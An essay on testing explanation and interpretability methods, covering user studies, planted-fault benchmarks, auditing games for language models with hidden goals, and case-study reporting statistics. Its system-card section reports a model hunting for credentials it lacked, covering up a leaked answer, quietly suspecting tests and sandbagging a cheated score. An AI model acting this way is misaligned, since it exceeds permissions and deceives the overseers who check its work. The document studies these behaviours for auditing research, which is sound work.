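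To test whether people would notice the planted fault, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained.

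| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work well in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much. Almost half of the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Everyone answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, and no comparison group did this without seeing the explanations. The students also never saw a reliable classifier, so we can't tell whether LIME would have lowered their trust in that too.

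A second experiment in the same paper did include a better model for comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell writing about atheism from writing about Christianity. One relied partly on accidental clues, such as authors' names. It got 94.0% right on test documents from the same source as its training data, but only 57.3% on web pages. The other, trained without many of these clues, got 88.6% and 69.0%. Someone who relied on the first test would have picked the worse classifier. Most participants picked the better one after seeing explanations for a handful of documents. They did so more often when a program had chosen documents that covered many important words than when the documents were chosen at random.

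### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a similar shortcut by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Heatmaps from most of the methods they tried correctly highlighted the background.

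In the same study, people made only limited use of the heatmaps. The 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated each model from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). The median rating for a model with a planted background shortcut was 2 or 3, depending on the heatmap method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They might have relied more on the heatmaps if the subject had been less familiar to them than dogs.

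In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays and photographs of dogs, so that the added signal was paired with one label. To check that a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how many switched to that label. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

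They then gave both kinds of model images containing the tag and measured how closely each heatmap matched one that highlights only the tag. A perfect match scores 1. These are the results for dogs:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

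A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on it. With the gradient method, the sound model's heatmaps matched slightly better than the faulty model's. The methods separated the two models more clearly on X-rays of hands. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people a little warier, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training examples also gave the sound model a 3. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV rejected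 the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the prediction, so it can detect the tag only if the user thinks to test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts after all. It compares explanations of faulty and sound models, using a score that works for every type of explanation. However, an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison, and the explanations of two models can differ measurably without either model's explanations looking wrong on their own.

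### Can people predict the model better?

Researchers can learn whether an explanation is plausible by asking people whether it is clear, but it is more useful to test whether explanations help people predict the model's behaviour. Researchers can show one group some inputs with the model's outputs, show another group the same cases with explanations added, and ask both to predict the outputs for new inputs. The new inputs should come without explanations, since a heatmap for the label "wolf" might reveal the answer.

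A third group should get extra examples instead of explanations. Suppose the first group predicts 60% of the new outputs correctly, the second 70% and the third 72%. The explanations helped, but the extra examples helped at least as much.

The evidence from such studies is not encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020 in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. A large study from 2021, which they cite in their later paper, found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. (Simulation scoring asks a similar question about feature labels, with a language model in place of the person.)

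Most researchers don't seem to test explanations with people. Suh and colleagues, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of these by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested their explanations with people.

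Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the search terms left out the common phrase "user study", so a paper whose abstract reported a user study could still be counted as having none. The true share is probably closer to the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found among papers introducing explanation methods.

The papers that Suh and colleagues did read also had problems. Of the 237 that were on topic, 109 had no test with people, although their titles or abstracts used phrases that suggested one. Thirteen of the other 128 didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some asked participants to choose between the new explanation and one with obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors.

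### Blind audits of language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to identify it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model was trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader, as did the model that recommended chocolate for a soup. Three of the four teams identified the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

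Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't replay the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that play instead of people. An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. To find the goal, the agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

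Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then listed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, so wrong guesses listed alongside a right one didn't lower its success rate.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
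|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated program that looks for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Activity inside the model shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

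The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do helped on some of the easier models, averaging a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

A reader who saw only one case from the same study would overrate sparse autoencoders. Their features helped the agent very little across all the models, but they helped a lot with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had the features. Three other tools did better on this model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of the 16 attempts.

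In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help an AI agent predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to cite a false rule, and some learned no explanation. The agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 others.

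| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation learned | Accuracy, truthful model | Accuracy, misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

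If the model was truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods helped consistently. Circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs like the one for the Dallas prompt, did not. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that generated many possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and took a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The program had the advantage of being given the rule's form, but its results show that the internal tools added little.

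An audit should also include sound models, or a check on everything the auditor reports. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) includes such a check. Its researchers fixed the rules for judging in advance and planted flaws in the output of 32 models trained on real patient data. A language model that could see only predictions found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check against the audited model. The unexpected medical relationships it reported held in later patients no more often than those from a simple statistical scan.

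In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), the auditor had to classify five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign. A person working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours, which random guessing would do once in 32 tries. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it by averaging and summarising thousands of them. The person found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, so close study of a few selected cases was essential to catching these models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made this a fairly easy test.

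### Who chooses the test?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that researchers usually invent a new evaluation for each paper, which lets them pick measures that make their own method look good. The film review containing "superb" and "recommend" shows how easy this would be, since two reasonable deletion tests gave different results about which word better explained the prediction.

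To avoid hand-picking his evidence, Casper looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at a leading 2021 conference. In his view, none of the four tested its method on anything of practical value. The selection rule is fair, but the sample is tiny. Even if half of all such papers included a good test, four chosen at random would all lack one about 6% of the time.

Casper and colleagues also built a test of the kind he recommends, planting 12 triggers in an image classifier and using nine methods to generate images that might reveal them. People then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice quiz. Even with the better methods, they chose the right answer less than half the time on average. Combining all nine methods worked best.

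One reply to Casper is that good general tests already exist. Causal scrubbing, for example, replaces the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Casper agrees that this is valuable, though he sees pitfalls. Researchers also remain free to use a different test when causal scrubbing gives a poor result. Lindsey and colleagues would reply differently, because they think the discoveries a method leads to are a better measure of its value than any score. But researchers would still choose which discoveries to show.

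Shared benchmarks answer the criticism more directly. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a common collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, but warned that success in current tests might not carry over to real use. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers four tasks and five language models. One part scores circuits of different sizes by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. The other tests claims about where a model stores a given piece of information by changing the activity there and checking whether the output changes as expected.

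Sparse autoencoders are popular, but their features were no better than plain neurons for locating information. A method that learns from labelled examples did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which teams improved their circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components whose contribution was unstable.

With a common benchmark, researchers can't choose their own measure, but the shared measure can still be wrong. Most of the benchmark's models have no planted answer, and circuits are scored on how well they reproduce the model's output. A circuit can reproduce the output well and still mix two mechanisms, as the one that combined addition with entity binding did.

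### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Intensive training on one odd behaviour may leave traces that ordinary training would not. If so, a method could do well on planted faults but miss faults that arise naturally. Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. both acknowledge this risk.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

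How hard a quirk was to find depended on how the researchers had planted it. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training, and it usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the replies of the original ones. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators. No simple correction would make the results comparable, because the difficulty ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

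These results support the objection but don't settle it. Even the most realistic quirks were planted, in models with only about a billion parameters, and no comparable success rate is available for natural faults.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* on the same rules with a gentler method, which recovered much of the lost ability. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words score highest at a middle layer of the network, improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. Across 19 models based on the work of Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also revealed more about the planted quirk in models that did better on a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of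 0.76.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that does poorly on simple planted rules is unlikely to work in a real audit. That follows only if the planted rules are easier in every relevant way, and the logit lens may have failed on some of their models because training had damaged them. The correlations don't prove this, but they are a reason to repeat such tests on less damaged models before giving up on a tool.

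Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, with each quirk appearing equally often. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking each model for damage, and suggest averaging its weights with the original model's to undo some of that damage.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. It measures whether an explanation helps an AI agent predict the results of counterfactual experiments, in which researchers change something and see whether the model's answer changes. The results show whether the agent's predictions were right, so nobody has to know the model's fault in advance. But the method can check only the changes somebody thinks to try, so it could miss the influence of a hospital tag that nobody suspects.

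## How to select and report a case study

A method that does well on planted faults can still mislead people if the researcher who uses it shows only her best results. Most of the remedies are simple, but several work only if she adopts them before she sees how her cases turn out. Suppose she has found one poem in which a language model seems to plan its rhyme. To report it well, she could take these steps:

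1. Define the set of cases, for example all couplets that the model writes when given first lines from a named anthology. A percentage means little until readers know what it is a percentage of.
2. Fix the rule for choosing cases, for example the first 20 lines after shuffling the anthology with a stated seed. If she chooses later, she will probably favour the clear ones without meaning to.
3. Record every case she tries, including graphs she glanced at and put aside, because the best of 50 attempts is almost no evidence that a method works.
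4. Write down the feature labels and the expected result of each intervention before running it. Otherwise she can adjust a label to fit whatever happens, and no result could count against it.
5. Print some failures and some randomly chosen cases beside the chosen one, so that readers can see what an ordinary result looks like.
6. State whether she is claiming that planning exists, that it is common, or that her method detects it reliably. Each claim needs different evidence, and readers tend to assume the broadest.

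*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends stating which rival explanations remain open. If a search covered only a short list of candidate explanations, readers should treat that list as an assumption rather than a finding.

If she claims that planning is common, the sample matters most.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose the mechanism operates in a share p of the defined cases. A random sample of n cases will all show it with probability pⁿ. To find the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with n successes out of n, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

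p = 0.05^(1/n).

If n randomly chosen cases include no failures, the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is 5% for one case and 86% for 20. The corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n.

When a sample contains both successes and failures, the true share of successes could be higher or lower than the share in the sample, so the range has two ends. After five successes in 20, the lower end is the share at which five or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the share at which five or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

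| Result in a random sample | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 case | The share is above 5% |
| 20 successes in 20 cases | The share is above 86% |
| 5 successes in 20 cases | The share is between about 9% and 49% |
| 25 successes in 100 cases | The share is between about 17% and 35% |
| 0 failures in 100 cases | The failure rate is below about 3% |

Twenty cases can show that a mechanism is very common, but they are too few to tell whether it occurs in 10% or 45% of cases. Increasing the sample to 100 narrows the range of plausible shares by a little more than half.

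These limits don't apply to hand-picked cases, because the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the cases at random. Suppose the model plans only 10% of its poems. A researcher who looks through 200 poems will find about 20 planned ones and can report only those. Readers who apply the formula to 20 successes out of 20 will conclude that the model plans at least 86% of its poems.

Choosing cases before seeing the results doesn't prevent selection bias if a researcher chooses the ones that look easy. In an anthology of poems, for example, the model may handle short poems with simple rhymes differently from the rest, and no formula can correct for the difference. Twenty rewordings of one first line also don't count as 20 independent cases, since they may all succeed or fail together.

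The limits also describe only the test's results. If her test wrongly identifies planning in some poems, a larger sample will make her estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

One of the best case studies with a proper follow-up began with a single odd heatmap. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

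The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. On one photograph, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. The researchers then went through the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same horse-themed website. Nobody seems to have noticed the problem for almost a decade.

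The heatmap alone could have been misleading, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the photograph as a horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed to "horse".

These edits confirmed that the tag could decide the answer, but not how much of the classifier's behaviour it explained. To find out, the researchers compared the heatmaps of all the horse photographs in the test set. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

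1. Make a heatmap for every image.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, in this case a grid of 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Have a person inspect the groups that stand out.

The classifier's heatmaps fell into four groups. One highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The tag groups did not appear when the researchers instead clustered the photographs or the neural network's heatmaps.

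Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the horse photographs with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the neural network's results differed little between the two groups. This comparison is better evidence about the classifier's general behaviour than the edits are, because it covers all the horse photographs in the test set.

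The paper's claim that the classifier relied mainly on the tag is probably too strong. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many horses some other way, such as by the hurdles. It fits the evidence better to say that the classifier relied on the tag when there was one. Adding the tag to several hundred random photographs of other things, and counting how many the classifier then labelled "horse", would have measured how strong the effect was.

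Looking at all the cases also revealed an unexpected problem. The researchers had inspected the neural network's heatmaps by eye for all 20 categories and found nothing wrong with how it recognised aeroplanes. Clustering revealed a group of aeroplane photographs in which the network was using the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually added a strip of plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

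Interpreting the overall numbers still required individual cases. The neural network's success at finding horses varied with whether the picture contained a hurdle, but its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and its rider rather than the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, so the difference could come from the pose and need not mean that the network relied on hurdles too.

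### Case studies in a system card

A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses the model's internal activity to explain several individual outputs. It describes how Anthropic chose some of these outputs in much more detail than others.

| Cases described | How Anthropic chose them | Totals given with them | Claim |
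|---|---|---|---|
| Three episodes from training | Unusually active features, then automated sorting and manual review | None | Monitoring internal activity can be useful |
| Two coding sessions with overly aggressive actions | As representative examples | None | They illustrate a wider tendency |
| Two cover-ups of wrongdoing | From a few rare cases | No exact number | This happened in earlier versions of the model |
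| Four conversations in which the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so | Flagged by two different tools | Shares of all turns, and a comparison with ordinary use | This occurs at a measured rate |
| One possible case of deliberate underperformance | Manual review of everything an automated grader flagged | 1,000 transcripts, 20 reviewed, one case | This was rare in these tests |

To choose the three training episodes, Anthropic started with features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activity would rank in the top 1% of a comparison set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model under study reading a story about deception. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups. In one of the episodes, the model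 under study searched the file system for its task's grading criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

This is a sensible way to find things worth investigating, and Anthropic describes the episodes as a few examples out of many more. But a flag alone is weak evidence, because if there were 50 features that varied independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would be in the top 1% for at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To judge how well the monitoring works, readers would need to know how many transcripts the system flagged and how many of those were concerning.

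One of the two aggressive sessions shows why researchers should write down predictions. The model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change, so it searched for them, eventually in the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout. Moderately strengthening this feature made the model search less, though someone might expect it to search more. The model searched less because it more often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model tried ordinary methods instead.

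In some other settings, moderate strengthening of the feature increased the bad behaviour, while further strengthening reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature brings the forbidden action to mind and, at higher activity, also triggers something like guilt, which leads to refusal. That may be right, but the explanation would fit an increase, a decrease, or one followed by the other. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the direction of the effect on new transcripts and was usually right.

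The two cover-ups support the claim that such behavior can occur. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it without saying so, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The evidence is fairly good because the model wrote out this reasoning, so the interpretation doesn't depend only on feature labels. Anthropic says it did not observe such cover-ups in the final version. It also warns that its analyses of internal activity used various early versions, so the examples may not represent the released model.

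The reporting is better for the conversations in which the model seemed to suspect a test. Anthropic removed transcripts that mentioned testing, then checked the model's turns in the rest with an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It found no sign of suspicion in 83.0% of turns, unclear signs in 9.4% and suspicion in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. For comparison, it examined about 2,700 turns from 465 ordinary coding sessions at the company and found unspoken suspicion in seven (0.3%).

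The difference is much too large to be due to sampling chance, but the rates depend on the verbaliser, which Anthropic says may invent details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train a verbaliser together with a second model that reconstructs the activity from the verbaliser's description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers therefore used other methods to check their case studies, many of which came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

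The comparison sessions also differed from the tests in more than one way. Many of the tests involved dramatic scenarios, such as a threatened shutdown, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of suspicion may be more common in real high-stakes situations. The four printed conversations are probably clearer than most because the verbaliser and a second tool both flagged them. Overall, the two tools agreed only weakly.

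Anthropic's search for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, comes closest to following the steps above. Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: all 403 from the non-biological tests of the final model, and 597 chosen at random from biological tests of a version without the usual safety training. A language model graded each transcript for signs of underperformance or other concerning behaviour. A researcher then read all 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above a fixed threshold, and the card lists what they contained. The listed categories add up to 21, so one may appear twice. Five were late refusals, in which the model completed the task and then objected to it. In the only real instance of something like sandbagging, the model had found a way to cheat and chose a less accurate answer, still obtained by cheating, so that its score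 would look less suspicious.

Readers can therefore see which transcripts the case was chosen from. But the true rate may be higher than the one in 1,000 found, because the grader may have missed some cases. To check, a researcher could read 100 random transcripts from the 980 or so that the grader passed. Even if she found nothing, there could still be almost 30 missed cases among the 980. She would need to read most of them to rule out more than a few missed cases, so it might be better to plant known examples of sandbagging and count how many the grader catches.

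Anthropic now regularly includes analyses of this kind in its assessments. It tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again has a section on the model's internals.

### Preregistration and its limits

Preregistration means publicly stating the hypotheses, experiments and planned analysis before seeing the results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argues that its main benefit is separating exploratory work, which looks for patterns, from confirmatory work, which tests them. Readers can then tell whether a researcher predicted a result or noticed it afterwards. By this argument, exploratory work does not need preregistration.

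*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a researcher who doesn't know every detail in advance can register how she will choose settings, or run preliminary experiments first, as long as she keeps them clearly separate from the test. If she doesn't know which layer to intervene on for the poem, she could register that she will pick the layer with the largest effect on 20 poems and then measure the effect at that layer on 100 others.

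There are reasonable objections. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) considers it impractical to copy the rules that epidemiologists use, because model development is exploratory. It suggests regularly releasing new data or changing which data serve as the test set instead. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written partly as a dialogue, warns that if preregistered papers seem more trustworthy and are easier to publish, supervisors may steer their students towards confirmatory work and away from exploration. That would be a loss, because exploring even one odd heatmap can reveal a fault that went unnoticed for years.

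Preregistration is also easier to fake here than in medicine. A clinical trial may take years, but a researcher can run a prompt through a public model in seconds, register the result as a prediction, and run the prompt again. Nobody could tell from the registration that she had already seen the result. It helps if someone else draws the test cases after the researcher has registered her plan, or if the plan concerns a model that isn't available yet.

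A researcher can avoid most of the conflict between exploring freely and reporting a fair result by using one sample for discovery and a fresh one for confirmation. For example, she could draw 120 first lines at random and set aside 100 without looking at them. She can use the other 20 to try things out, changing labels, switching layers and dropping ideas. When she has a hypothesis, she writes down the features, the layer, the strength of the intervention and what will count as success, then runs the test once on the 100. If it succeeds on 40, she can report that the intervention works on roughly 30% to 50% of such lines.

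She must not add the 20 exploratory cases to this count, because she shaped the hypothesis to fit them. If the test fails and she looks through the 100 to find out why, they become exploratory too, and she needs new lines for the next test. She can still include the original poem in the paper as the example that led to the test.

### Are these checks too expensive?

The most obvious objection to these practices is that they take too long. If one attribution graph takes an hour or two to interpret, a random sample of 20 takes 20 to 40 hours, and a small team may prefer to spend that time looking for something new.

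Explaining a case usually takes much longer than testing it. A researcher could study three graphs closely, then run one intervention on 100 random prompts and use a program to check whether the answers changed as predicted. Recording every attempt takes almost no effort if the software does it automatically.

Checking a case study often takes little computation, too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can estimate how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the cases they already have. This reuses saved activity, so they don't need to run the model again. Comparisons with null models can be just as quick. For training-data attribution, Li and colleagues scored 1,000 queries against about 233,000 training examples in seven seconds, so anyone who prints the top document for one striking query could also print it for ten random ones. The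 seven seconds don't include building the index of training examples, but the researcher has to build that for the striking query anyway.

Some checks still take a lot of compute, especially those that require retraining a large model many times. A researcher who can't run them can make a smaller claim, such as "We found one poem in which changing these features changed the rhyme." That claim doesn't require a random sample, and it is worth publishing if nobody knew that the model could do it.
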